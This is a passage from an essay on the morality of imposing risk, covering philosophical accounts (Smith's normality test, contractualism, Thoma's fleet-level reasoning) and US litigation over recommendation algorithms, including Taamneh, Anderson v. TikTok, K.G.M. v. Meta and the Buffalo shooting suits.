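McCarthy answers that imposing any risk on someone, however small, infringes a right, but that a good enough reason can justify the infringement. For example, someone who will die without a drug may take it from a stranger's cupboard, even though this infringes the stranger's right to it. But wanting toast is a weak reason, and if it can justify infringing the rights of everyone in the building, those rights are worth very little.

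McCarthy also has to explain why making toast is allowed and playing roulette with 100,000 revolvers isn't. He says that the roulette player intends to impose a risk, while the person making toast only foresees one. Smith replies with the example of a man whose toaster is broken. A stranger offers him a slice of toast if he will play roulette on his neighbour, and he agrees, though he has no wish to endanger anyone. This is hardly better than playing for fun. Conversely, a man who makes toast purely because it slightly endangers his neighbour has a nasty character, but nobody may break his fingers to stop him. Smith's examples suggest that intention doesn't explain why the man in case A has a right against what the woman does, though it matters a great deal to how much blame she deserves.

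### Paying for harm, adding it up, or exchanging risks

A rule that people may take risks as long as they pay for any resulting harm cannot explain the sleeping housemate's complaint, because she would get nothing under it. Negligence law roughly follows this rule. In *Negligence Without Harm*, Adar and Perry (2022) explain that someone who has merely been exposed to a risk has no claim, even if the risk was foreseeable and unreasonable, though they argue that this should change. The rule also fails when the victim dies or the person responsible has no money. Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that liability after the event is not enough by itself to govern the developers of the most advanced AI models, and that regulators or independent experts should check their precautions beforehand.

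Nozick considers paying everybody who bears a risk, whether or not they are hurt. This would be fairer, but he concedes that working out the payments would be enormously expensive. He suggests a cheaper arrangement that lets people sell the right to whatever their estates would receive if a risk killed them. If the estate would receive £10 million and the chance of death is one in a million, that right is worth at most £10.

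Others would compare an activity's total benefits with its total expected harm. Sven Ove Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) explains that professional risk analysts often define a risk as the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by how bad it would be. Comparing totals permits making toast, but it also permits some games of roulette. With 100,000 revolvers and a life valued at £10 million, the expected cost of pulling the trigger is about £17, so anyone who values the enjoyment at more than that may go ahead. The comparison leaves out the objection that the sleeper's life isn't the player's to gamble with.

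Hansson prefers to start by presuming that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk. Others may override this right only if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. For example, drivers endanger one another, but each gets to drive. Charles Fried had earlier made a similar suggestion, and Nozick objected that a child killed by a car never gets the benefit of driving one.

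Fair exchange gives sensible answers in the three test cases. The company's users run a tiny risk in return for a service they want. The landlord's tenants bear a risk so that he can save a caretaker's wages, and they get nothing for it unless he lowers the rent or runs the building better. The man in case A gets nothing in return. The proposal is less helpful for people outside the exchange, such as a pedestrian attacked by a stranger acting on a chatbot's advice. The pedestrian may never have used a chatbot, and it is hard to say what would be a fair return for him.

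### Harm that needs no explanation

Smith proposes that we have been measuring the wrong kind of risk. If a toaster fire kills a neighbour, people will want an explanation, such as that the wiring was faulty and everyone was asleep. If a game of roulette kills the sleeper, no such explanation is needed, even with 100,000 revolvers, because the bullet had to be in some chamber and it was in this one. Smith calls an outcome abnormal to the extent that it needs a special explanation beyond the action itself, regardless of how often it happens. A particular set of winning lottery numbers is therefore not abnormal, even though it is extremely improbable.

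On his view, people have a right against any act that could harm them without anything abnormal happening. This solves both of the problems that a probability threshold faces. Adding empty revolvers never makes the sleeper's death abnormal. Spreading a risk over more people doesn't avoid violating rights either, because if it would be normal for somebody in a group to be harmed, it must be normal for at least one particular member to be harmed.

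Suppose a high fence and a law against trespass keep people away from the river, but so many live nearby that the chance of poisoning somebody is the same as before. Any poisoning would now need explaining, so Smith accepts the awkward consequence that dumping the chemical there might infringe nobody's rights. Smith thinks that anyone who still considers this worse than dumping it in the pond must appeal to something other than individual rights.

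Suppose two companies like the one in case C each seriously injure one user in a million. The first company's model gives dangerous advice when an unlucky series of random draws leads to it. This can happen without any malfunction, so the injury needs no special explanation. By Smith's test, the company is playing Russian roulette with a very large number of revolvers, and it infringes the rights of every user who hasn't agreed to the risk. The second company's service injures someone only if a filter crashes, the backup fails too, and the user overlooks a warning. Each of those injuries would need a special explanation, so this company may infringe nobody's rights, even though both companies confidently expect ten injuries in ten million uses.

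Smith's test has some merit, because a company that can explain its injuries only by saying that the model happened to draw a bad answer has made injury part of the normal working of its service. But the test would be a poor guide for engineers. Suppose the first company adds another model to check every answer, and it misses one dangerous answer in a thousand, also at random. The chance of injury falls to one in a billion, about the same as for toast, but any injury would still be normal in Smith's sense, because the second model has only lowered the odds. A cruder filter that stopped half the dangerous answers and failed only when it crashed might do better on Smith's test while leaving users in far more danger.

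It is also unclear what counts as a special explanation. If the first company set the temperature to zero, the same rare questions might produce dangerous answers nearly every time. An investigator could then explain an injury by the odd wording of the user's question, though users would be no safer. Smith acknowledges that the answer can depend on how specifically we describe the action, and he offers no general rule.

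His test is most convincing as an explanation of why long odds don't excuse someone who plays with another person's life. He doesn't claim it replaces probability. He thinks there are two legitimate ideas of risk, and that roulette with more revolvers may still be morally preferable to roulette with one.

### Complaints before and after the event

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism is another way to decide which risks are acceptable. In this theory, an act is right if it follows principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and we compare people's complaints one at a time instead of adding them together. So we should save one person from death rather than spare any number of people a mild headache, because no single headache is as bad as a death.

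Contractualists disagree about what to do when nobody knows who will be harmed. Suppose a town of a thousand people is choosing software to run its water supply. The first system will certainly kill one known resident, Mrs Hall, who has a rare illness. The second will kill one resident at random, so each faces a one-in-a-thousand risk. If the town buys neither, nobody dies, but the water is slightly worse and everyone loses 0.05 on a scale where a life in full health is worth 10 and death is worth 0 (Rüger 2018, *On Ex Ante Contractualism*).

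| Choice | Strongest complaint before the event | Strongest complaint after it | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mrs Hall dies | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| One resident dies by chance | 0.01 | 10 | 10 |
| Neither system | 0.05 | 0.05 | 50 |

Someone who adds up losses would be indifferent between the two systems and would reject the third choice. An *ex post* contractualist looks at how people will actually fare. Someone will die under either system, and that person's complaint is far stronger than anyone's complaint about the water, so this contractualist concludes that the town should buy neither. Scanlon originally held this view, as Suikkanen notes in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*. An *ex ante* contractualist discounts each complaint by the probability of the harm beforehand, and would choose the second system.

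(If the risks were independent, a death would be practically certain only in a much larger town.)

Johann Frick defends the *ex ante* view with an example about vaccines, which Rüger recounts. A million children will die of a virus unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one of each child's legs. The other gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. A doctor with only one patient, who cared only about her, would choose the second vaccine. Giving it to a million children just repeats that choice, and the doctor can tell every family that it was in their child's best interest. Similarly, each resident of the town can expect 9.99 with the second system and 9.95 without it.

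Each view has serious problems. James's *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) observes that if people can object on the basis of actual outcomes, most public policy is hard to justify, because nearly any large project will harm someone. But if only expected outcomes count, it is unclear how contractualism differs from cost-benefit analysis.

The two do differ over Mrs Hall. A cost-benefit analyst has no reason to prefer the second system to the one that kills her, while an *ex ante* contractualist has a strong one. This resembles Simons's demand for a special justification when one person bears most of a risk. Rüger objects that *ex ante* contractualism makes too much depend on what we happen to know. He imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. You must let him either shoot the one hostage whose box isn't bulletproof, who will die and lose 10, or shoot at the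 other 25, who will be scarred by splinters and lose 0.5 each. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, both kinds of contractualist would save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage faces either a 1/26 chance of dying, an expected loss of 0.38, or a 25/26 chance of being scarred, an expected loss of 0.48. An *ex ante* contractualist would then let the villain kill whoever is in the weak box.

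This objection is especially pressing for companies that could use their data to find out which users are in the weak box. As long as a company doesn't look, every user has only a tiny complaint. Frick would excuse a company for not looking if the search would cost an unreasonable amount, but not if it could run a cheap test on data it already had. Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they live under. That would at least give weight to the person who will die, before anyone knows who it is.

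### Is a risk itself a harm?

On a purely *ex post* view, the 999 residents who survive have nothing to complain about. But they might complain that the risk itself harmed them. Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, thinks that it can, because people prefer not to be in danger and frustrating that preference makes them worse off even if nothing else happens. John Oberdiek thinks that risks harm people by taking away safe options. Someone who lays a trap on a path makes it unsafe to walk there, whether or not anybody steps in the trap. Jotwell's *Are Risks Wrong?* (2013), a review of his work, explains that he deliberately sets aside any distress the risk may cause because he wants to know whether risking in its purest form is wrong.

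In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe (2021) rejects both accounts. In one example, Beth aims a revolver at Adam, who hasn't noticed her. She reasonably believes that it holds one live bullet and five empty chambers, but the bullet is a blank. As far as Beth knows, Adam has a one-in-six chance of dying. But this risk exists only in her mind, and Rowe argues that it therefore can't set back Adam's interests.

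Suppose instead that the danger is real. Beth connects a gun to a machine holding twenty numbered balls, and the gun will shoot Adam if the machine draws number 13. Rowe imagines a perfect predictor who knows that number 13 won't come up. A guardian who cared about Adam's interests and knew the prediction would pay nothing to have the machine switched off, so Rowe concludes that the spinning balls did not harm Adam. Such a predictor is not very far-fetched for an AI agent, since a computer's random draws usually come from a formula.

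Rowe seems right that Adam is no worse off, since Adam didn't buy or sell anything. One might reply that a guardian without the prediction would pay a great deal. Similarly, a losing lottery ticket is worthless to anyone who knows the result, but its owner could have sold it before the draw. This shows that risks can cost people money when they have to act on them. A tenant who moves out because of the landlord's lift, or pays more for life insurance, has lost money even if the lift never drops.

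Beth may still have wronged him. A person who reads a friend's diary, learns nothing interesting and puts it back has wronged the friend without making her life worse. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, defends a right not to be exposed to risks of serious harm without sufficient reason, alongside a right to do some things that put others at risk. His defense doesn't require risks to be harms. Rowe also accepts that imposing a risk can be wrong, though he thinks it is less wrong than it would be if the risk were a harm in itself.

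### One use or the whole fleet?

If people have a right not to be exposed to risk without sufficient reason, someone has to judge whether the reason is sufficient. A landlord who uses an AI agent is considering one building, while the company that made the agent may be choosing for fifty thousand buildings. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, shows that the two can reasonably judge the same choice differently. She calls this the moral proxy problem, because an AI system acts on somebody's behalf and it is often unclear whose.

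Suppose a self-driving car is approaching a person who is stumbling at the side of the road. If it stays in its lane, there is a 0.3% chance that it will kill him. If it changes lanes, there is a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills the two people in another car. Changing lanes means fewer expected deaths, 0.002 instead of 0.003. Thoma thinks that many human drivers would stay in lane even after careful thought, to rule out killing two people, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. But if a designer is settling 100,000 such choices at once, staying in lane would kill about 300 people. Changing lanes would kill about 200, with less than a 1% chance of killing more than 250. From the designer's position, the cautious choice looks worse because it would kill about 100 more people.

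Engineers usually program systems to maximize the expected value of their goals, which implicitly takes the designer's side. Thoma sees a problem with either approach. If cars copy the caution of individual drivers, more people will almost certainly die. If designers decide for the whole fleet, users are subject to choices they would not have made, and it may be unfair to hold them responsible.

The argument for the fleet depends on two things that designers can't take for granted. One is that the better option is better by a clear margin. In another of Thoma's examples, a rescue centre can save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. Over a hundred emergencies, the gamble almost always saves more people. She adds that a centre concerned only with the expected number of lives saved would still gamble if the chance were 34%. But after a hundred emergencies, there would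 be about a 46% chance that it had saved fewer people than the safe choice would have. It would have to gamble more than 30,000 times to bring that chance below 0.5%.

The other is that the outcomes are independent, as Thoma assumes. Cars that run the same software may share a flaw, in which case large numbers are much less reassuring.

Totals can also hide who bears the risk. Having the cars change lanes protects people at the roadside but endangers people in other cars. Most people are sometimes at the roadside and sometimes in a car, so the policy lowers the risk to nearly everyone, and the designer can justify it to each of them, much as Frick's doctor can. If the cars instead saved lives overall by driving faster through one poor district, the designer could not offer that justification to the people who live there. A designer should compare policies across the whole fleet, but also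 check how each policy affects the people who fare worst under it.

Responsibility can still be divided, as in Hilbert's layers. The maker of the landlord's agent might let it restart stuck lifts remotely because this prevents more injuries than it causes across fifty thousand buildings. The maker should then answer for that policy, and the landlord should answer for using the agent in a building whose lift has a faulty brake.

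### What the odds discount

A one-in-a-thousand chance of injuring somebody is a much weaker reason against an act than the certainty of injuring them, because the reason weakens roughly in proportion to the probability. An ambulance driver may take a small risk of hitting a pedestrian to reach a dying patient, but she may not run a pedestrian over to get there. If the reasons for acting are strong enough and nobody bears an unfair share of the risk, people who were exposed to the risk but not harmed have no complaint. Most users of a careful company in case C are in this position.

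When the reasons are not strong enough, the people at risk have been wronged, and the wrong does not shrink in proportion to the odds. A sleeper who learned that her housemate had used 100,000 revolvers instead of one would be relieved, but she would hardly think the game 100,000 times less bad. Likewise, the managers who refused to spend half a penny per use to make their service safer wronged every user, including those never hurt, though each only slightly.

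How much low odds reduce the wrong depends partly on why they are low. A landlord who would accept a 1% chance of injuring his tenant to save a caretaker's wages, but not a 2% chance, gives the tenant's safety some weight, though far too little. One who would accept 60% gives it almost none. In case A, the odds are one in six only because the woman's agent can do no better, and she would be glad if they were higher. If the agent worked only one time in six hundred, the police would have less reason to break down a door to stop her, but she would be treating the man with the same contempt.

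## Recommendation algorithms: harm spread across millions of users

Case C has real counterparts. Instagram, YouTube and TikTok use software to choose posts and videos for an enormous number of people. Most come to no harm, but a few are harmed, and some of those users or their families have sued. American courts have ruled on enough of these claims to show when being unable to predict which user would be hurt helps a company's defense.

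### How a feed reaches a vulnerable user

A feed ranked by engagement starts with whatever the user is most likely to watch, like or share. Real systems are complicated and mostly secret, but a simplified one might work like this. Maya, who is 14 and anxious about her weight, opens a video app.

1. The software picks a few hundred candidates from millions of videos, mostly ones that resemble what she has watched before.
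2. A model predicts how many seconds she will watch each one. It predicts 12 seconds for a cooking clip and 5 for a clip about extreme dieting, because most girls her age scroll past those.
3. The software shows her the videos with the highest predictions, plus a few picked at random in case she likes something new. One of the random picks is the dieting clip.
4. Maya watches all 40 seconds of it and feels worse. The software records the 40 seconds but nothing about how she felt.
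5. The model averages its old prediction with the new observation, so its prediction for dieting clips rises from 5 seconds to 22.5. They now rank above cooking, and her feed fills up with them.

A classmate gets the same clip, scrolls past after two seconds and rarely sees another.

Somebody at the company chose to rank videos by watching time, though nobody chose to send dieting videos to Maya, and the engineers might be horrified to learn that she got them. Hilbert would divide responsibility for the feed between the company, which could have added warnings or used a less addictive design, and the adults who use it or let their children use it. The random pick in step 3 matters less than it seems to, because the same thing could have happened without any randomness in the software if a friend had sent Maya the clip.

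### Three uncertain links

A recommendation does harm only if the software shows somebody the material and that person reacts badly to it. In some cases, the person must also do something to others. Suppose an app has 100 million users and shows violent racist videos to 1% of them. One viewer in a thousand comes to believe the videos, and one believer in a thousand attacks somebody. These invented figures give a million viewers, a thousand believers and, on average, one attack. The company could count the viewers and perhaps estimate the number of believers, but it could not be confident that any attack would happen, since the chance of none is about 37%.

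The first two links depend on each other, because the ranking sends material to the people who linger on it. Suppose that dieting videos would harm 1,000 of an app's million users. If the app shows the videos to 10,000 people at random, about ten vulnerable users will see them. If it shows them to the 10,000 who linger longest, and half of the vulnerable users are in that group, 500 vulnerable users will see them. A test on random volunteers would understate the danger by a factor of fifty.

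### What the audits counted

Hilbert's article cites an estimate, from a meta-analysis he led, that 8–10% of algorithmic recommendations are potentially harmful. The meta-analysis, *8%–10% of algorithmic recommendations are ‘bad’, but…* (Hilbert, Thakur and colleagues, 2023), combined 151 audits from 33 studies. In an audit, researchers typically search a platform or follow its suggestions and measure what share of the results is bad. The average across all the audits was 10.1%. Leaving out the three most extreme audits reduced it to 8.9%, and trimming both ends of the range reduced it to 7.6%. The median was lower than the average, at 5.9%, because a few audits with very high rates pulled the average up. The highest rate came from a 2016 study of YouTube Kids, in which 94.9% of the recommendations that followed an unsuitable video were also unsuitable.

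These figures cover only what the software showed, and Hilbert and colleagues make no claim about how many people it harmed. They define a bad recommendation as potentially harmful content, which includes conspiracy theories and biased job adverts as well as material that could damage a child's mental health.

The estimate also doesn't mean that 8–10% of what an ordinary person sees is bad, because each audit counts equally, however many people use the platform, and some researchers deliberately searched for terms such as "flat earth". YouTube accounts for 86 of the audits and Instagram for one. Hilbert and colleagues found no significant difference between platforms, but the averages ranged from 7.6% for Twitter to 13% for search engines, and most platforms had so few audits that a real difference could easily have been missed. The figures may also be out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic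 Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that findings about TikTok reproduce poorly and stay valid only briefly.

The results are more informative about "rabbit holes", in which one bad video leads to more:

| Researchers started from | Bad recommendations | Good recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Bad material | 10.5% | 14.6% |
| Good material | 3.3% | 37.5% |

So bad material led to more bad material, but good recommendations were still more common than bad ones. The 3.3% figure leaves out four audits from a study of children's channels on YouTube. Including them raises it to 9.5%, and the difference in bad recommendations is no longer significant. Hilbert and colleagues think this may mean children are at particular risk of being led to bad material.

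They also found no correlation across audits between the number of good recommendations and the number of bad ones. They take this as a sign that companies could reduce bad recommendations without losing good ones. If so, that would matter a great deal in a negligence case, but comparing different audits can't show that any one company could have done so.

### Helping everyone alike

On New Year's Day 2017, a gunman acting for Islamic State killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under an American statute that covers anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to an act of international terrorism. They said the companies had known for years that Islamic State used their platforms to recruit and raise money, had removed too little of its material, and had recommended it to people likely to be interested.

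The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Liability for helping a wrongdoer requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong. The companies' algorithms matched any content with any user who was likely to watch it, so they treated Islamic State's content like anyone else's. The family did not claim that the gunman had used the platforms to plan the attack. The Court thought the companies had been mostly passive, and that the result might be different if a company made a special effort to promote a terrorist group.

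The companies knew that terrorists were among their users, just as a telephone company knows that some of its customers are arranging burglaries. This was statistical knowledge, like that of the company in case C, and it did not make the companies participants in this attack.

A company can still be to blame for harm caused by a neutral algorithm, although *Taamneh* is sometimes taken to mean otherwise. Maya's app was neutral in the Court's sense because it applied the same rule to her and to her classmate. That shows the company was not singling her out or trying to spread extreme dieting, but not that it took reasonable care. The Supreme Court was not deciding an ordinary negligence claim in *Taamneh*.

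### Whose speech is a recommendation?

Many claims fail before a court considers anyone's state of mind. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, courts may not treat an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. If a man posts a libel on a forum, the victim can sue him but not the forum. Where this immunity applies, the company's carelessness and the likelihood of harm make no difference. In *Taamneh* the Supreme Court did not need to decide whether the immunity covers recommendations, and lower courts disagree.

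Victims of Hamas attacks and their families sued Facebook in *Force v. Facebook* (2019). The federal appeals court in New York held that a platform keeps its immunity when an algorithm recommends the content, according to Midpage's *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. Another federal appeals court took a similar view in 2025, in a lawsuit against Meta by the daughter of a man killed in the 2015 Charleston church shooting.

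The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached the opposite result in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). Nylah Anderson was ten when TikTok's "For You" page showed her a video of the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. She tried it and died. Her mother alleged that TikTok knew its algorithm was recommending such videos to children and knew that children had died. A lower court dismissed her claims, citing Section 230. The Third Circuit revived much of the case because it regarded the recommendation as TikTok's own expression, and Section 230 protects a company only from liability for other people's expression.

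The court relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, decided a few weeks earlier, in which the Supreme Court said that platforms engage in expression when they select and arrange other people's posts. It reasoned that if a feed counts as the platform's own speech for constitutional protection, it also does when someone sues. But the Supreme Court expressly left open whether a feed that responds only to what users do online is expression, and Maya's feed works roughly that way. The Third Circuit said TikTok's algorithm did not depend solely on a user's own inputs.

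*Anderson* removed TikTok's Section 230 defence but did not decide whether TikTok was at fault. Nylah's mother would still have to prove that it was, and that the recommendation caused her daughter's death. TikTok could still argue that its speech is protected by the First Amendment, the free-speech guarantee in the US Constitution. In 2025 a divided New York appeals court accepted both defences, according to a summary by the law firm Cahill (2025). It held that recommending content is publishing, which Section 230 protects, and also an editorial decision, which the First Amendment protects.

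The Supreme Court had not settled the disagreement when Hilbert's article appeared at the end of October 2026. In August, the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that Section 230 can be a defence to liability but does not make a company immune from being sued, as Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* reports. Meta therefore could not appeal on this point before trial, and Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Allows Thousands of Social Media Suits Over User Addiction Claims* (2026) reports that thousands of lawsuits could go ahead. The same month, Meta asked the Supreme Court to review a Nevada ruling that let the state's attorney general pursue similar claims, according to MediaPost's *Meta To SCOTUS* (2026).

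### K.G.M. v. Meta

A 20-year-old woman, called K.G.M. in court papers, brought the first of these addiction cases to reach a jury. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that she said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had made her mental health worse. Her claim listed anxiety, depression, body dysmorphia (a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance) and suicidal thoughts. She sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap, but TikTok and Snap settled before the trial.

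To get around Section 230, her lawyers blamed the platforms' design instead of anything users had posted. They pointed to infinite scroll, which makes a feed endless, and autoplay, which starts the next video without a click. They had a precedent in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), where a court let parents whose sons had died in a high-speed crash sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. The filter could encourage dangerous driving regardless of what anyone posted.

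K.G.M. won in negligence, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains, although people often call hers a defective-product case. Her product liability claims never reached the jury because the court decided that social media platforms are not products. Her lawyers therefore had to show that the companies had been careless, which made it important what the companies knew. According to Daily Journal's *Beyond the warning label*, internal research showed that Meta knew its platforms were harming teenage girls' mental health and went on optimizing for engagement. Some of Meta's research had been public since the former employee Frances Haugen leaked it. According to one headline, one in five teenagers felt worse about themselves because of Instagram. Meta replied that 37% in the same research felt better, as Hilbert and colleagues recount. That is a fair point about Instagram's overall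 effect, but helping a larger group doesn't excuse a company for carelessly harming a smaller one. Both figures are also self-reports, which are weak evidence about causes.

The hardest question was whether the platforms had caused K.G.M.'s illness. Meta attributed it to other things in her life and argued that if anything on Instagram had hurt her, it was the content. In November 2025, Judge Carolyn Kuhl let the case go to trial (Los Angeles Superior Court, 2025). She said Meta could make its argument about content to the jury, but that there was evidence that features drawing K.G.M. into compulsive viewing had been a "substantial factor" in her harm. Kuhl refused to treat Meta as immune merely because K.G.M. would have been unharmed without the content. Almost any harm on social media depends on some content, so such a rule would shield nearly every design from liability.

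Jurors then had to decide whether each company's negligence was a substantial factor. California's standard instruction defines this as a factor that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm and that is more than remote or trivial. It need not be the only cause (Thomson Reuters, 2026), so a difficult childhood was no defence by itself. The companies also argued that no warning would have changed how K.G.M. used their platforms, and that she kept watching because of the videos, not the scrolling (Product Law Perspective, 2026).

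The jury found for K.G.M. on 25 March 2026 after more than 40 hours of deliberation. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and held Meta 70% responsible and YouTube 30%. Daily Journal's *Punitive damages awarded after Meta YouTube negligence verdict* reports that the jurors split 10–2 on questions about negligence and added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. The damages total $6 million, and Meta's share is $4.2 million.

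On the *Verdict form compensatory damages and claim of punitive conduct*, the jurors had to divide 100% of the responsibility between Meta and YouTube, with no line for her family, her school or the companies that had settled. The 70% figure therefore only compares the two defendants and does not mean that Instagram caused 70% of her illness.

To award punitive damages, the jurors had to find clear and convincing evidence of "malice, oppression, or fraud". They could do so without finding that the companies wanted to hurt children, because malice in California law includes despicable conduct with a wilful and conscious disregard for other people's safety, which is closer to recklessness than to purpose. *Court Upholds Historic $6M Verdict Against Meta and Google*, an account by the Social Media Victims Law Center, a law firm that represents families in these cases, describes Kuhl's later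 finding about Meta's conduct in similar words.

By Duff's test of failure, the companies did not intend K.G.M.'s depression, since no plan of theirs would have failed if she had been happy. It is harder to say whether they intended her compulsive use. A company that earns money from attention wants her to keep watching, and if she can't stop, the design is working. Its managers could reply that they wanted the viewing hours and would have been just as pleased to get them from a contented user. But that reply is weak if they knew that the hours came largely from people who were struggling to stop.

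Both companies asked Kuhl to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She refused in June in a 26-page ruling (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*). She held that Section 230 does not cover the companies' design choices and noted that jurors had been told repeatedly not to consider content (American Bazaar, 2026, *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit*). Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July and YouTube on 13 July, with their arguments to follow (So, 2026, *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict*), so the verdict is not final.

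### The case for the platforms

Meta's spokesperson said that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". Good evidence supports at least the first half of that claim. Hilbert and colleagues report that most studies find only a small negative association between well-being and the use of social media or digital technology, with a correlation of about −0.12, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation between people. Part of that correlation may exist because unhappy teenagers spend more time online. Families, schools, genes and a pandemic also affect how teenagers feel. A jury that hears one sad life story and sees one rich defendant may conclude that the defendant caused an illness that would have happened anyway.

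The companies are right that such figures could not prove an individual claim. By the share-of-harm calculation, a claimant with only statistics would have to show that the platform more than doubled her risk. But K.G.M. did not rely on statistics alone, and a small average effect is compatible with a severe effect on a few people. Hilbert and colleagues point out that childhood lead exposure has a correlation of only −0.11 with adult IQ, and governments have spent decades reducing that exposure. Most users are unharmed, which is a good reason not to close Instagram but a much weaker reason not to fix a feature that is dangerous to some users.

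The two sides still dispute how much jurors should hear about other causes of the harm. Before the next round of trials in California, they argued over whether to tell jurors about alleged domestic violence in the claimants' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. Jurors would find it hard to judge causation fairly without that evidence, but it might also lead them to blame only the parents.

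Free-speech critics, many of whom dislike Meta, raise a different objection. In Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), Mike Masnick asks readers to imagine an Instagram with the same infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations, but where every video shows paint drying. Nobody would get addicted or sue. He concludes that the features do harm only through the content they deliver, so a claim about design is really a claim about content. Every website must decide how to display what people post, even if it just puts the newest first. If each such decision can lead to a lawsuit, Section 230 protects almost nothing, and a small forum can't afford the lawyers that Meta can.

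This is a weak argument about causation. Nobody would get addicted to a slot machine that never paid out, but it doesn't follow that the design of slot machines has nothing to do with gambling addiction. The legal argument is stronger, because much of a publisher's job is deciding what to show people and in what order.

One way to separate the two kinds of claim is to imagine different content that is just as gripping. If Maya's feed had been full of football and she had still lost sleep and stopped seeing her friends, her complaint would be about the design. It would be partly about the content if the videos harmed her by convincing her that she was fat. K.G.M. complained of addiction, which fits a design claim well, and body dysmorphia, which fits less well, although Instagram's beauty filters, which Hilbert says the judge counted as design, might explain some of it. Jurors who had been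 told to ignore content can't have found it easy to separate the two.

*What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech*, from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, argues that almost everything an AI system does reflects some design decision. It warns that if calling an output "design" is enough to avoid the protections for speech, developers may make their models refuse lawful questions on sensitive subjects. This is a real danger, and courts could reduce it by requiring plaintiffs to identify a feature that creates a foreseeable risk by itself. Ranking by engagement is the hardest feature to classify, because it selects content but without regard to what the content is. One federal judge in California has said that predictive algorithms that show children "interesting" content are not protected speech, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause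 Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. *On Algorithms, Expression, and the First Amendment* (2026), from the companies' trade association, CCIA, maintains that curating content by algorithm is constitutionally protected.

### The Buffalo shooting

In May 2022 Payton Gendron killed ten Black people and wounded three others at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. He later told a court that he "believed what I read online and acted out of hate". Survivors and relatives sued online platforms, saying they had built addictive services that promoted extreme content and helped radicalize him. A New York appeals court dismissed the case in 2025 on grounds of immunity and free speech.

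On 23 November 2026 the state's highest court also ruled for the companies, by four votes to three, as Peltz (2026) reports in *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*. But it gave a different reason for Meta, Google and Reddit. The majority held that Gendron's crime was not a natural and foreseeable consequence of the design of their platforms, and was "so extraordinary as to sever the causal chain". Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, points out that the ruling is narrow, because the majority limited it in a footnote to cases where the allegedly addictive features harmed the attacker and not the people suing. Judge Halligan, whose vote decided the case, agreed with the three dissenters that the families had properly alleged that the companies "tortiously designed addictive products". So a New York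 claimant like K.G.M. might well get to trial.

Halligan did not find liability here, partly because Gendron had planned the attack painstakingly and she knew of no court that had held provocative content to be the legal cause of a violent crime. She also feared that if a correlation between social media use and a kind of harmful act were enough, companies would be liable for a vast range of their users' acts. The dissenters would have let a jury decide. They noted that Gendron had called himself an online "addict" in his diary and written that his mental health had "seriously degraded".

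The majority's word "extraordinary" could refer to the attack's rarity or to Gendron's choice to kill people, which he made knowingly and after long preparation. Rarity is a poor excuse for a company with hundreds of millions of users. Gendron's choice is the better ground for the decision. It would count against the families even if such attacks were common, for the same reason that a drug user's free decision to inject himself broke the causal chain in *Kennedy*. That ground is weaker, though, if a platform's design had damaged Gendron's capacity to choose.

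### What each ruling turned on

| Ruling | What decided it | Did chance matter? |
|---|---|---|
| *Force* (2019) | Immunity | No |
| *Taamneh* (2023) | Intent and knowledge | Partly: knowing that some users were terrorists was not enough |
| *Anderson* (2024) | No immunity for the platform's own expression | No |
| New York appeals court, Buffalo (2025) | Immunity and free speech | No |
| *K.G.M.* (2026) | Carelessness, causation and conscious disregard | Yes, in the dispute over other causes, but the jury found against the companies |
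| New York's highest court, Buffalo (2026) | Causation, for Meta, Google and Reddit | Yes: the shooter's reaction was too extraordinary |

None of these courts excused a company because it couldn't predict what its software would show a particular user. The companies benefited mostly from uncertainty about people, especially when the victim was harmed by someone else's deliberate crime. K.G.M.'s case involved no such crime. The jury had to decide only whether the companies had been careless and whether their carelessness had contributed to her illness. It could find both without finding that the companies had known she in particular would fall ill.
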